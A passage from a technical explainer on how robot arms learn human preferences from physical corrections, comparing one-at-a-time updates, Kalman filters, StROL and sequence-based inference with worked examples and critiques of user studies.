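The researchers then made the simulated person's corrections imprecise. They drew each one from a bell curve around the perfect correction and shifted the curve towards the person's body, so that someone trying to lower the cup also tended to pull it closer. On average, this person had to correct the one-at-a-time robot during 3.56 time steps, about a third fewer than the 5.24 for the all-at-once robot. The all-at-once robot learned early in the trip that distance from the person mattered, and the person had to undo this later.

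This simulation suits the one-at-a-time rule because the simulated person wanted to change only one feature. Even so, the rule could succeed only if the downward part of the correction was usually larger than the accidental pull towards the person's body. A stronger pull would have made the rule update the wrong feature. The result shows how much the rule can help when its assumption holds, but not how often the assumption holds for real people.

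### Twelve people and two learning rules

To test whether people mean every change their push makes, Losey and colleagues asked twelve people from the University of California, Berkeley, to correct a JACO2 robot arm. The participants were aged 18 to 30, eleven had technical backgrounds, and none had used the arm before. The arm took a cup from the person and put it down on the table. Its objective included path length, distance from the table and the cup's orientation.

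In the height task, the arm carried the cup too high but had the right weight on orientation. In the height-and-angle task, it also held the cup at the wrong angle, so both weights needed correcting. Each person did both tasks with both learning rules. As in the first study, the researchers balanced the order and showed participants the initial and desired trajectories.

The table shows how one-at-a-time learning compared with all-at-once learning.

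| Measure | Height task | Height-and-angle task |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of final weights with the true ones | no significant difference | better |
| Regret of the final plan | not lower | lower |
| Error in the cup's orientation, final plan | smaller | smaller |
| Error in distance from the table, final plan | larger | smaller |
| Updates in the wrong direction | fewer | fewer |
| Interaction time and force | no significant difference | no significant difference |

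The researchers measured agreement by the dot product of the learned and true weights. The learning rule had a significant effect overall (F(1, 81) = 29.86, p < 0.0001), but the size of the effect depended on the task (F(1, 81) = 13.07, p < 0.01). One-at-a-time learning was clearly better on the height-and-angle task (p < 0.0001). The dot product is an imperfect measure because doubling weights that are already correct would double the score. Regret doesn't improve just because the weights are larger, and it was also lower with one-at-a-time learning on this task.

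The results for the two features explain why the height task came out mixed. One-at-a-time learning left a smaller error in the cup's orientation on both tasks (F(1, 81) = 11.30, p < 0.01). It also reduced the error in distance from the table on the height-and-angle task (p < 0.0001), but increased it on the height task (p < 0.001). So on the height task, it better preserved the orientation weight, which was already right, but was worse at correcting the table-distance weight.

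One-at-a-time learning also led to fewer updates in the wrong direction for the weights on orientation (F(1, 81) = 44.91) and distance from the table (F(1, 81) = 22.02), both p < 0.0001. Part of this reduction is automatic, because the all-at-once rule can change both weights at every time step, while the one-at-a-time rule changes only one and so has about half as many chances to be wrong. A robot that picked a feature at random would also make fewer wrong updates. To show that the rule picks well, the researchers would need to report what share of its updates went the wrong way.

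A related measure was the total distance the weights moved during learning, which is longer if the robot keeps learning things and unlearning them. One-at-a-time learning significantly shortened this distance on the height task (p < 0.0001). In their discussion, Losey and colleagues also list a shorter distance as an advantage on the height-and-angle task, but the difference there was not significant in their results.

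The study found no significant difference between the rules in how long or how hard people pushed, so the reduction of about a third in the simulation did not show up with real people. Regret was also similar overall for the trajectories the arm actually followed. A robot can finish with better weights without much improving the current trip, because part of the trip is over by the time it has learned them. The weights would be more useful if the robot kept them for its next trip.

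Participants nevertheless rated the one-at-a-time robot as better at updating the aspects they meant to change (F(1, 33) = 5.09, p = 0.031) and thought they had less need to undo what it had wrongly learned (F(1, 33) = 10.35, p < 0.01). Their ratings of how successful they felt as teachers and how difficult it was to undo a mistake did not differ significantly between robots.

The survey results are hard to interpret because the researchers told participants which rule the robot was using and how the rules differed, to reduce learning effects during the tasks. Someone who has just heard that a robot changes one feature at a time may expect it to make fewer mistakes and rate it more favorably. The explanation may also have changed how people pushed. The researchers didn't ask anyone to correct one feature at a time, but a person who knows the rule has a good reason to lower the cup first and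 straighten it afterwards. The study therefore tested the rule with people who understood it, and people who don't might push differently.

According to the original abstract, which Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI reproduces in *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), users teaching one feature at a time "perform better, especially in tasks that require changing multiple features". Losey and colleagues are more cautious in the later paper. They suggest that the rule helps because it simplifies a complicated teaching task, and say it is not yet clear whether it is the better choice when only one feature needs to change.

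### When the accidental change is larger

The rule did worse on the simpler task, which is surprising because a person who needs to change only one feature fits its assumption best. This may be because the rule treats the largest change as the intended one, but a push on a jointed arm may change another feature more.

Suppose the person pushes the cup down again, and the features change by (0.10, −0.15). The tilt is accidental but larger than the change in height. The one-at-a-time robot therefore lowers the weight on uprightness and ignores the change in height, which is the one the person intended. The next table shows the weights if this push follows the earlier one.

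| | All-at-once | One-at-a-time |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights (closeness, uprightness) | (0, 0.500) | (0, 0.500) |
| After a change of (0.20, −0.10) | (0.10, 0.450) | (0.10, 0.500) |
| After a change of (0.10, −0.15) | (0.15, 0.375) | (0.10, 0.425) |

After both pushes, the one-at-a-time robot has kept more of the correct weight on uprightness, because it made the mistake once instead of twice, but it has learned less about closeness to the table. The same pattern appeared in the height task, with a smaller error in orientation and a larger one in distance from the table.

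Losey and colleagues don't offer this explanation, and they don't report which feature the rule picked at each time step. Someone could test it against their recordings. If the cup's orientation rarely changed more than its height when people pushed the arm down, the explanation is wrong. The all-at-once robot may also have ended up lower because its accidental updates reduced the weight on orientation, and an arm penalized less for tilting the cup may be able to plan a lower path.

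A bad guess does less harm when both weights are wrong. If the person lowers and straightens the cup in one movement, closeness might change by 0.10 and uprightness by 0.15. The rule then raises only the weight on uprightness. That weight did need to change, and the robot can learn about closeness at the next time step.

The rule can also pick the right feature at first and then switch to the wrong one during a long push. Suppose someone holds the cup low and their grip keeps it slightly tilted. At first the closeness and tilt features change by (0.20, −0.10), so the robot learns about closeness and lowers its plan. The plan is now nearer to the person's hand, so they need less downward force, and the next changes might be (0.15, −0.10) and then (0.08, −0.10). The tilt change is now the larger one, so from then on the robot learns from the tilt. The rule has no minimum size for a change,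 so it keeps updating some weight for as long as the person's force changes any feature. To avoid teaching the robot to tilt the cup, the person has to let go soon after the arm has learned the right height.

### The scale of each feature

Finding which feature changed most means comparing centimetres with degrees, so the answer depends on how the designer scales the features. Suppose a push lowers the cup by an average of 10 centimetres over the trip and tilts it by an average of 6 degrees. If the designer divides height by a range of one metre and tilt by a range of 90 degrees, the changes are 0.10 and about 0.07, and the robot learns about height. If the designer decides that no sensible path tilts a cup by more than 30 degrees and uses that as the range, the same push gives a tilt change of 0.20, and the robot learns about tilt.

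Scaling also affects the all-at-once update, but more gradually. If the designer slightly increases the scale of one feature, its weight has a slightly larger effect after each push. Under the one-at-a-time rule, the same adjustment can change which feature's weight the robot updates.

Losey and colleagues say in a footnote that they normalised all the features to have the same sensitivity, but they don't specify what the features should be equally sensitive to. The derivation requires features whose counts respond equally to changes in their own weights, because this makes every J_i the same length. To interpret a push, it would be more useful to know how much each feature usually changes when a person is trying to change something else. If people typically tilt the cup by 0.15 whenever they lower it, a tilt of 0.15 is weak evidence of what they want, but the same tilt in the other direction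 may be strong evidence. A designer could measure these accidental changes by asking a few people to correct one feature at a time, and then compare each new push with them.

### Features that change together

Some features change together even when the person makes no mistake. If a laptop is on the table, carrying the cup closer to the table also brings it closer to the laptop. A person who wants the cup low accepts this, although they might prefer to keep it away from the laptop if they could do both.

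The derivation allows for such cases, but the simplification removes this advantage. Take three features in the order closeness to the table, distance from the laptop, and uprightness. Suppose that

J_table = (1, −0.8, 0), J_laptop = (−0.8, 1, 0), J_upright = (0, 0, 1),

and that a push changes the features by (0.10, −0.08, −0.12). The three dot products have sizes of 0.164, 0.160 and 0.12, so the full method narrowly concludes that the person meant to lower the cup. Moving closer to the laptop counts as further evidence for this, because it is what a plan with a higher weight on the table would also do. The simplified rule looks at each entry separately, finds that uprightness changed most, and updates the wrong weight.

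The full method would also change more than one number. Its intended change lies along J_table, so it includes some loss of distance from the laptop. The simplified rule sets that entry to zero, which is probably better here because the person never wanted staying away from the laptop to matter less.

The experiment used only two or three features, which people could easily understand, so it did not test how well the rule works with many overlapping ones. Losey and colleagues acknowledge that practical objectives will have more features, some of them less intuitive. Each added feature is another that could accidentally change more than the intended one. The rule also can't detect that a relevant feature is missing. If the robot has a feature for distance from the table but none for uprightness, the table feature may be the only one that changes when someone straightens the cup. In *Quantifying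 Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), corrections meant to keep the cup upright changed the weight on distance from the table in this way.

### Letting the person say what they meant

The size of a change is only one clue to what the person intended. *StROL* (Mehta, Meng and colleagues, 2023) still learns from the push alone but modifies the learning rule beforehand to tolerate noise and bias. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lets the person explain the push in words.

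Their robot gives a language model the person's words, the change in the features, the current weights and a description of the surroundings. The language model marks each feature as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). Each feature's learning rate is α times the sum of its mark and a very small number, so the weights of irrelevant features hardly change. If someone says "lower" while making the push that changed the features by (0.10, −0.15), the language model should mark closeness as relevant and uprightness as irrelevant. With initial weights of (0, 0.50) and α = 0.5, this adjustment alone would give new weights of almost exactly (0.05, 0.50), whereas the one-at-a-time rule would give (0, 0.425).

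The language model also estimates how far each relevant weight should move and gives a confidence level for each estimate. The robot combines these estimates with the evidence from the push. It doesn't have to assume that the person meant to change only one feature, so someone can ask it to hold a cup both lower and straighter.

Abi Nader and colleagues report that adding language reduced the error in the learned reward by more than 70 per cent compared with learning from physical corrections alone. They tested the method on robotic manipulation and in a driving simulator, where people corrected a virtual car with a gaming steering wheel. A correction made with a wheel has far fewer ways to go wrong than one made on a seven-jointed arm. The method also depends on how specific people's words are. "Stay away from the cones" identifies one feature, but "stay away!" could refer to a cone or to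 the puddle next to it. The language model may then mark both as relevant, and the robot has to rely more on the push to work out which the person meant.

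## How much should one noisy push change the estimate?

The one-at-a-time rule determines which weight a push should change, and the learning rate α sets how far that weight moves. In both cup papers, α stays fixed, so the twentieth push can count as much as the first, even if it contradicts the other nineteen. The robot also keeps no record of how much evidence it has for each weight. A dozen pushes may have changed the laptop weight and none the table weight, but the list of weights would not show this.

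A small learning rate α makes one slip less harmful, but people then have to push more often to teach the robot. A designer could instead let the rate depend on what the robot has already learned, or redesign the learning rule around the mistakes people are likely to make.

### Weights with a margin of error

In *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, Losey and O'Malley (2018) replaced α with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. The hidden quantity is the person's weights, θ, and each measurement is the feature count of a corrected trajectory. The filter assumes that the person aims for the best trajectory under θ and misses by a random amount with variance N. It also lets θ drift between corrections by a random amount with variance D, because people may not know exactly what they want.

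The robot stores its estimate θ̂ and the variance P of that estimate. With one weight, each correction leads to three calculations:

G = (P + D)H / (H²(P + D) + N)
θ̂ ← θ̂ + G(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))
P ← (1 − GH)(P + D)

H is the rate at which the planned trajectory's feature count changes with the weight. The second line is the all-at-once update with the gain, G, in place of α. With several weights, P becomes a covariance matrix, which also captures how errors in different weights are correlated. The columns of H are then the lists J_i from the previous section.

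Suppose the best feature count equals the weight, so H = 1, and let N = 1 and D = 0. The robot starts with an estimate of 0 and a variance of 1. The first correction has a feature count of 0.6. The gain is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, so the estimate rises to 0.3 and the variance falls to 1/2. A second correction with the same feature count has a gain of 0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 1/3. The estimate moves a third of the way from 0.3 to 0.6, reaching 0.4, and the variance falls to 1/3. By the twentieth correction, the gain is 1/21.

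This is the right behaviour if people's errors are random. With a fixed rate of 0.5 and the same noise, the estimate keeps moving around the right value with a variance of 1/3, so after twenty pushes it is no more accurate than the filter's estimate after two.

The fixed rate can work better for other kinds of error. The next table shows the results of both rules on the same example for a person who initially wants a weight of 0.6.

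| What the person does | Estimate with fixed rate of 0.5 | Estimate with Kalman filter |
|---|---|---|
| Makes 20 accurate corrections | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Then slips once, giving a reading of −1 | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| Instead changes their mind to 0 and makes 10 more corrections | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Makes 20 corrections that each go a third of the way to the right trajectory | 0.58 | 0.36 |

The filter handles the slip much better, but it responds slowly to a change of mind. Allowing for drift would help. With D = 0.1, the gain levels off at about 0.27, so the filter ends up with a fixed learning rate. A fixed rate is therefore reasonable for someone whose preferences keep changing.

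The last row shows a harder problem, in which the person pushes the cup only part of the way down. The push improves the trajectory, which is all the preference perceptron requires. The filter, however, treats the improved trajectory as a noisy attempt at the best one. Its uncertainty shrinks before the estimate reaches the right value, and the estimate then changes too slowly to get there.

### Uses for the uncertainty

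Losey and O'Malley first used the variance to choose situations where a correction would teach the robot more. Before each trip, the robot considers starting positions or arrangements of objects and picks the one that would leave the smallest covariance. If the laptop is far from the planned path, for example, a local correction doesn't change the laptop feature, so the robot can't learn about the laptop. A path between the laptop and the table is best when the robot is equally unsure about both, and a path nearer the table is better when it is less sure about the table.

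A robot can choose its starting position in a real kitchen, but it would need a virtual scene to try different places for the laptop. This kind of active learning happens between trips, so the arm doesn't test a person's preferences while carrying their coffee.

The formula for P doesn't include the correction itself, so the robot can choose a scene in advance, but the filter can't detect when its confidence is misplaced. In the simple example, readings of 0.6 and 0.6 give a variance of 1/3, and so do readings of 5 and −5. If the designer sets N too low, the robot becomes too certain however erratically the person pushes.

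The second use begins when the corrections stop and the robot has to carry the cup without supervision, though its estimates of some weights may still be uncertain. For k weights, it lists 2k + 1 possible settings: its estimate, and the settings one standard deviation either way along each direction the covariance defines. A risk-averse robot chooses the trajectory whose lowest reward across the list is highest. This is hard to compute for an arm, so as a shortcut Losey and O'Malley found the best reward available under each setting and planned with the setting for which that reward was lowest.

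In their simulations, a robot that was unsure whether to cross the table stayed off it. But the cautious choice depends on how the designer defines the feature. Suppose the robot believes its weight on closeness to the table could be −0.3, 0.2 or 0.7, and nothing else affects the reward. A risk-averse robot plans for the lowest weight, −0.3, so it makes closeness as small as possible and carries the cup high. If the designer measures height instead, the same beliefs become weights of −0.7, −0.2 and 0.3, so the robot minimises height and carries the cup low. This problem is less serious for a laptop, because a feature count of zero naturally means the arm never went near it.

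### Simulated corrections with a bias

Losey and O'Malley tested the filter with a simulated person who wanted the arm to weight one feature at +1 and another at −1. The features described moving over a laptop and a table, and there were 48 possible scenes. The person's corrections broke the filter's assumption of random error because they moved only the waypoint with the largest error towards its place on the trajectory the person wanted.

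Over 100 runs in randomly chosen scenes, the filter estimated the weights more accurately and had less regret than the preference perceptron. The filter also did better than the perceptron when the robot chose the scenes, although the researchers ran this version only once because its choices were deterministic. Choosing scenes helped most when the robot already had a good estimate of one weight (0.9, when the true value was 1) and had to learn the other.

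The researchers set the perceptron's learning rate at each stage to the filter's average gain to make the comparison fair, so the experiment doesn't test a shrinking rate against a fixed one. The filter's advantage must therefore come mainly from how it divides the learning between weights and scenes. The bias was also mild, since each correction moved a waypoint towards the right trajectory, whereas a person who accidentally pulls the cup towards their body moves it somewhere they don't want it.

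Computing each gain also takes more planning than using a fixed rate. The simulations used a version of the filter that normally tries 2k + 1 settings of k weights, so learning three weights means planning seven trajectories. There may be time for this between trips, but it is much harder to do while someone is holding the arm.

### Changing the learning rule in advance

Mehta and colleagues' method, StROL, keeps a single estimate with no variance. It treats learning as a dynamical system whose state is the error in the weights, e = θ − θ̂. The system should come to rest at e = 0.

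If a push changes the estimate by δ, the new error is e − δ. The error shrinks when ‖e − δ‖² < ‖e‖², which simplifies to

‖δ‖² < 2e · δ.

This is a Lyapunov condition, which control engineers use to prove that a system converges. They find a quantity that is zero only at the desired resting point and show that it falls at every step. Here that quantity is the squared error. One push that satisfies the condition brings the estimate closer to the truth, but the estimate converges only if later pushes also satisfy the condition.

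With one weight and an error of 0.4, any change between 0 and 0.8 reduces the error. A change of 0.7 overshoots but leaves a smaller error of −0.3. A change of 0.9 leaves a larger error of −0.5. If the person then pushes back too hard, the estimate can swing the other way again. Mehta and colleagues give the example of an arm that alternates between avoiding a pitcher and approaching it because the person keeps overcorrecting.

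The robot can't check the condition during a trip because it doesn't know θ, so StROL trains beforehand on simulated people. It draws a set of true weights from a prior, finds the push that would best teach those weights under the original learning rule, and adds noise to that push. It then trains a neural network to adjust the resulting update so that the sum of ‖δ‖² − 2e · δ over the simulated pushes is as low as possible. This sum can fall even if a few pushes still make the estimate worse.

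Mehta and colleagues limit StROL's adjustment to the size of the original update. With one weight, the network can therefore cancel the change a push would have made, or up to double it, but can't reverse it. If a person pushes in the wrong direction, StROL can at best ignore the push.

The prior has a strong effect. In one example, the person wants the arm either to avoid a laptop or to go straight over it. Under the original rule, similar pushes could produce quite different weights. After training, the robot learns from a wide range of pushes to avoid the laptop, and from pushes in the opposite range to ignore it. This helps someone who pushes clumsily, provided they want one of the two behaviors the designer expected.

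### StROL's results

In one set of simulations, people had five time steps to teach an arm which of two objects to reach and which to avoid. The next table gives the average regret over 100 runs reported in the project's code repository, VT-Collab's *StROL RAL*. Noise and bias are percentages of the largest possible push.

| Simulated people | Standard rule, all weights | One-at-a-time | StROL |
|---|---|---|---|
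| 25% noise, as in training | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.001 |
| No noise or bias | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 50% noise and 50% bias | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Preferences spread evenly, unlike the prior | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

StROL had a clear advantage even when the pushes contained no noise, so much of its benefit here must come from its prior over likely preferences rather than from filtering out mistakes. When the simulated people's preferences didn't follow that prior, StROL no longer differed significantly from the other two rules.

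However, a good model of people's mistakes can make up for a missing prior. In another simulation, Mehta and colleagues gave StROL a uniform prior and trained it on people with a constant bias of 25 per cent. It had lower regret than the other rules when people had both that bias and random noise. The original rule also mattered. A network that learned an entire rule from scratch had a regret of 3.69 under the training conditions.

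The benefits were smaller in a driving simulation with 250 runs, where a robot car estimated another driver's preferences. Under the training conditions, StROL's average error was 0.31, compared with 0.59 for the standard rule. With 50 per cent noise and bias, StROL's error was 1.09 and the standard rule's was 1.18, which was not a significant difference.

Twelve people then corrected a seven-jointed Franka arm as it carried a cup past a plate and a pitcher. They taught it three tasks with each of three rules: StROL, the one-at-a-time rule, and a rule that ignores pushes its features can't explain. The prior included the preferences for the first two tasks but not the third, in which the arm had to stay away from everything. These are the averages over all three tasks:

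| Learning rule | Regret | Time spent correcting |
|---|---|---|
| One-at-a-time | 4.90 | 2.50 seconds |
| Ignoring unexplained pushes | 2.42 | 2.22 seconds |
| StROL | 1.03 | 1.38 seconds |

Both advantages of StROL were statistically significant, and people rated it as more intuitive to teach. With the other two rules, some people gave up after a few corrections and left the arm on a bad path.

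These results are stronger evidence than those for the Kalman filter, because real people produced the errors. But two of the three tasks matched preferences that the designers had given StROL in advance, and the other rules had no such information. The averages also don't show how much StROL helped on the third task, which resembles meeting a person with unexpected preferences. The comparison didn't include the Kalman filter.

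### Are people's errors random?

Averaging can remove an error only if the error points in different directions at different times. *Force-velocity coupling limits human adaptation in physical human–robot interaction* (Edraki, Serré and colleagues, 2026) found that some forces people apply by accident follow a regular pattern.

They asked people to hold a robot's handle as it moved around a flat ellipse and to follow it without pushing or dragging, so any force was unintended. The robot was so stiff that the force hardly affected its path. In the first experiment, 18 blindfolded people followed the robot through three speed patterns, each taking three seconds per lap.

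Human hands slow down in tight curves. Their speed grows roughly with the cube root of the radius of curvature, a relation known as the one-third power law. The radius on the flat sides of this ellipse was 27 times the radius at its ends, so a natural movement would be three times as fast along the sides. One of the robot's patterns followed this law. Another kept the speed constant, as many robots do, and the third exaggerated the natural changes, with the robot moving nine times as fast along the sides as around the ends.

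People typically exerted 1 to 2 newtons of force under all three patterns, but less when the robot moved naturally. They tended to hold the handle back where the robot turned faster than a human hand would, and to push it forward where the robot turned more slowly. The details varied, but each person's forces were similar from lap to lap. Reversing the direction of travel made little difference, which suggests that the main cause was how people control their movements, not the mechanics of their joints. In a small follow-up with two people, the forces also resembled those from a 3-kilogram weight on the handle, so people may not have fully compensated for the inertia of their own arms.

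Practice didn't reliably remove these forces. In a second experiment, 41 people practised for three days. The forces fell only under the two unnatural patterns, and only for people who saw a cursor that changed colour when they pushed too hard.

These experiments show what can happen while someone keeps a hand on a moving arm, but not how accurate a deliberate push would be, because nobody was trying to correct the robot. One or two newtons is small compared with the 20 newtons needed to hold the cup down in the impedance control example, but 2 newtons would move that arm by a centimetre. A robot with a feature for speed could infer that the person wants it to take corners more slowly, when they were only struggling to keep up.

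The errors also change with the robot's performance. Wang and colleagues found that the 60 people supervising an arm in their study stepped in sooner when the robot was usually right. When it moved directly towards its goal, they corrected the better robot with an average of 14.2 per cent of its path left, compared with 4.6 per cent for the worse one. They were also more likely to miss necessary corrections in the first half of the session. A robot that improves as it learns may therefore receive pushes for smaller errors later on, but with a single value of N it treats every push as equally reliable.

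### What a steady bias does

Suppose someone wants a weight of 0.6 but always pushes too far, giving readings of 0.8. The estimate approaches 0.8 with either a fixed learning rate or a Kalman filter, and the Kalman filter also becomes more certain. In the earlier example, 99 readings bring the estimate to 0.79 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the filter assigns a low probability to the true value of 0.6. A cautious robot would then stop avoiding situations that depend on this weight, although its estimate is still wrong.

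The filter can't correct this bias by estimating it from the same readings. Someone who wants 0.8 and pushes accurately gives the same readings as someone who wants 0.6 and pushes too far. Once the arm has learned 0.8, the first person is satisfied and the second pushes back, but if that second push is also biased upwards, the filter still can't identify the bias. It needs other information, such as a few practice corrections towards a target already given to the robot.

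StROL can allow for a bias if the designer includes it in the simulated people. In the published tests the bias was constant, whereas the forces that Edraki and colleagues measured varied with the robot's speed, the shape of its path and the person. StROL's network also receives the arm's position and the robot's action, so it could in principle learn a bias that depends on them, but someone would first have to measure that bias.

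In a recent study, Wang and Fitzgerald found that a model trained on some people's corrections worked about as well on new people, both for identifying their goals and for predicting when they would intervene. This suggests a designer could learn part of the human model from recorded corrections instead of inventing it. However, their model hasn't yet controlled a robot that learns online, and people who make similar decisions about when to intervene may not make similar errors in the force they apply.

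People could also avoid some errors by correcting the robot without pushing its arm. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) lets a person move objects in the scene as another way to correct the robot. Someone who moves a laptop doesn't have to match the speed of a moving arm. A simpler remedy, based on the results of Edraki and colleagues, is to make the arm slow down in curves as a human hand would, so that people push it less by accident.

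### Choosing between the methods

The methods need different information before the first push.

| Method | What the designer must supply | Effect of a steady bias |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate | α | Learns the wrong weight |
| Kalman filter | Initial variance, measurement noise N, drift D | Learns the wrong weight and grows more certain of it |
| StROL | Likely preferences or a model of people's errors, and a limit on the adjustment | Can reduce the effect if the model includes the bias |

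StROL makes most sense for an arm with a narrow job, where a designer can list the preferences people are likely to have. Training for the user study took about 45 minutes on an ordinary eight-core computer, and retraining is needed only if the environment or the likely preferences change. The Kalman filter suits a robot that works with the same person over many trips better, because early corrections can guide what it learns next. For a single trip with a few pushes, a fixed rate may be enough, since the person can see a mistake and correct it.

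An experiment could test this by having the same people teach all three robots, with some preferences that match StROL's prior and some that don't. It should compare the Kalman filter with a rule whose learning rate stays fixed throughout. Researchers could then check how often the person's true weights end up within the filter's 95 per cent range. If they do in only half of the trials, the filter is overconfident. If the errors also point the same way each time a person teaches the robot, more pushes won't fix them, and the designer should start by measuring how people push.

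## Can each push be interpreted alone?

The all-at-once update adds up the evidence from separate pushes. This is valid only if the pushes are conditionally independent, which Losey and colleagues state as an assumption. Under this assumption, if you know the person's weights and the robot's current plan, earlier pushes don't help you predict the next one. This can fail even with the coffee cup. If a person lowers the cup, sees it tilt and twists it back, the twist is a response to the earlier push.

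A careful person could lower and straighten the cup in one movement. Li and Canberk describe a task where this is much harder. Two robot arms carry a full grocery bag between them towards a wet part of the table. The person wants the bag on a dry spot to the left, without the arms squeezing or stretching it, but can push only one arm at a time. When the person pushes the right arm to the left, the arms move closer together and squeeze the bag. The person then pushes the left arm the same way, and the bag recovers its shape.

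Suppose the robot's features are closeness to the dry spot and the shape of the bag, with initial weights of (0, 0.50). The first push changes the features by (0.30, −0.30) and the second by (0.30, 0.30). With α = 0.5, the all-at-once update gives weights of (0.15, 0.35) after the first push and (0.30, 0.50) after the second, so the weight on the bag's shape falls and then returns to its initial value.

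The error cancels here because each feature difference starts where the previous one ended, so they add up to the total change from the first trajectory to the last. But a robot that learns online replans after the first push. It now gives less weight to the bag's shape, so its new plan may squeeze the bag further. The second push then corrects that plan instead of the original one, and the person has to undo something the robot learned from the first push.

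### Scoring the whole sequence

Li and Canberk's method scores all the pushes together. Each push bends the trajectory that the previous push produced, using the same deformation formula as before, so K pushes produce K corrected trajectories. For each candidate set of weights θ, the robot calculates the accumulated evidence:

D(θ) = Σ ρ^(K−i) R(ξ_hⁱ; θ) − λ Σ ‖u_hⁱ‖².

Both sums run over the pushes, numbered i = 1 to K. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much earlier trajectories count. If ρ is 1, every trajectory counts equally, and if it is close to 0, almost all the reward comes from the last trajectory. The number λ sets the penalty for effort.

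The intermediate trajectories matter because people care about what happens along the way. Someone who wants to protect their groceries may squeeze the bag slightly for a moment, but they won't crush it to avoid an extra push.

The method treats the person as noisily rational, so the probability of a sequence grows exponentially with D(θ). To get an actual probability, the robot would have to divide by the total for every sequence of K pushes the person could have made. Li and Canberk approximate this total by the term for the best possible sequence, whose score is D*(θ). The likelihood is then

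P(pushes | θ) ≈ exp(D(θ) − D*(θ)).

Suppose the robot considers two objectives. The first is to reach the dry spot and keep the bag in shape, and the second is only to reach the dry spot. The person's pushes score 2 under the first objective and 3 under the second. Without the division, the second objective looks e (about 2.7) times as likely as the first.

But someone who cared only about the dry spot could have done much better by pushing straight there without restoring the bag. Say their best score was 4.5, while the best for someone who also cared about the bag was 2.2.

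| Objective | Score of the pushes | Best possible score | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry spot and bag shape | 2 | 2.2 | e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82 |
| Dry spot only | 3 | 4.5 | e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.22 |

If the two objectives were equally likely at the start, the first now has a probability of about 0.79, because the pushes are nearly perfect for someone who wants to protect the bag but poor for someone who wants to ignore it.

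The effort penalty also affects the robot's inference through the division. The force the person used is the same under every objective, so it cancels when the robot compares objectives, but the effort in the best possible sequence varies with the objective and doesn't cancel. If the original plan was already nearly right under some objective, the best sequence for that objective consists of very light touches. A person who pushed hard would score far below that sequence, so the robot treats the objective as unlikely.

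Like the approximation behind the all-at-once update, this one has a drawback. It accounts for the best score but not for how many other sequences score nearly as well. An objective that many different sequences would satisfy should assign a lower probability to each of them, and the approximate formula leaves out this effect.

### The cost of finding the best sequence

Finding D*(θ) means choosing when to make each push and how hard to push in each direction. Li and Canberk's program samples sets of times at random, uses gradients to find the best forces for each set, and keeps the highest score. This is slow, but it doesn't depend on what the person does, so the program can run before the task and store the results in a library. During the task, the robot only has to score the actual pushes under each candidate objective and look up the best score for that objective.

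A random search can miss the best sequence, which makes an objective look more likely than it should. If the search in the example had found a best score of only 3.5 for the second objective, its likelihood would have been 0.61 instead of 0.22.

The library also works only for the objectives and the initial trajectory it was built for. If the designer allows five values for each weight, three features give 125 objectives and six give 15,625. The library needs a best score for each objective at every number of pushes the person might make. Moving the wet patch or starting the arms somewhere else means rebuilding the library. An arm that uses the all-at-once update needs no library and can learn any combination of weights.

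The method has another problem if the robot replans during the task. Its formula always adds the bends from each push to the original plan, so once the robot switches to a new plan, the person is responding to a trajectory that isn't in the calculation. The designer also has to decide where one push ends and the next begins, which is easy with key presses but harder when someone keeps a hand on the arm and gradually changes direction.

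### Two studies of sequences

Li and Canberk compared three ways of learning. One used the whole sequence of pushes, another treated each push independently, and the third waited until the end and compared the final corrected trajectory with the original.

Fifteen people first corrected simulated robots in a web browser, using the arrow keys. The robots had to reach a goal, avoid a danger zone and keep their paths short. Pairs of robots also had to stay in formation, and a person could correct only one of them at a time. The sequence method was the most accurate overall. The final-trajectory method was about as accurate with one robot, because people could correct nearly everything, but its accuracy dropped sharply with two.

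Nine other people then pushed two Franka Panda arms carrying a grocery bag. Each person completed five episodes, 45 in total. The robot had to identify the person's objective from three candidates.

| Method | Average accuracy | Equivalent number of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sequence | 82% | 37 of 45 |
| Independent pushes | 31% | 14 of 45 |
| Final trajectory | 53% | 24 of 45 |

Treating the pushes independently was no better than guessing at random, which would be right about a third of the time. This method sometimes gave the right objective a high probability at first, but then lowered it as more pushes arrived. The first push made it look as though the bag's shape didn't matter, and later pushes didn't correct this.

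The final trajectory did better, but some parts of it kept the right distance from the obstacles and others kept the bag in shape, and no part had to do both. The intermediate trajectories showed more clearly what the person was trying to achieve.

These results are good evidence that ignoring the connections between pushes can cause serious errors when one push has to make something worse. They're weaker evidence that the sequence method would work in general. The robot only had to choose among three candidates, which always included the right answer, so it didn't have to learn precise weights. The researchers also assigned the objective, demonstrated the desired trajectory, and asked people to correct the robot as well as possible with little effort, which closely matches how the method models a person.

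The comparison may also overstate the benefit of interpreting the pushes as a sequence. Li and Canberk don't explain how they normalised the scores of the other two methods. If they didn't divide those scores by the best possible score under each objective, some of the improvement could come from the division alone. They could check by adding the division to the independent method and running it on the same pushes.

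### What happens before the push

Even a single push has a context. The person has been watching the robot, and something made them step in at that moment.

*Q-OIL* examined this question in 24 runs with eight people who supervised simulated robots. People tended to take over after the robot had stalled or lost ground, so progress over the preceding steps distinguished the moments when they took over much better than the value of the robot's current action did. The ratio of that action's value to the value of the best available action was almost the same whether or not people took over. This is evidence against the common assumption that people take over when the robot chooses a bad action.

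The researchers then built a simulated person who was more likely to intervene when recent progress fell below a threshold. They used it to rank six learning algorithms, and the ranking exactly matched the one from real people. But they had tuned the threshold on human data, and nobody in the study pushed a physical arm.

A study of people supervising mobile robots, *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), found a similar pattern. Novices waited for clear signs, such as the robot stopping, before intervening, and one participant deliberately gave the robot time to solve the problem on its own. Someone who waits like this is responding to several seconds of behaviour, so a robot that considers only the moment of the push may attribute the push to the wrong part of its motion.

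### Timing and the goal of a correction

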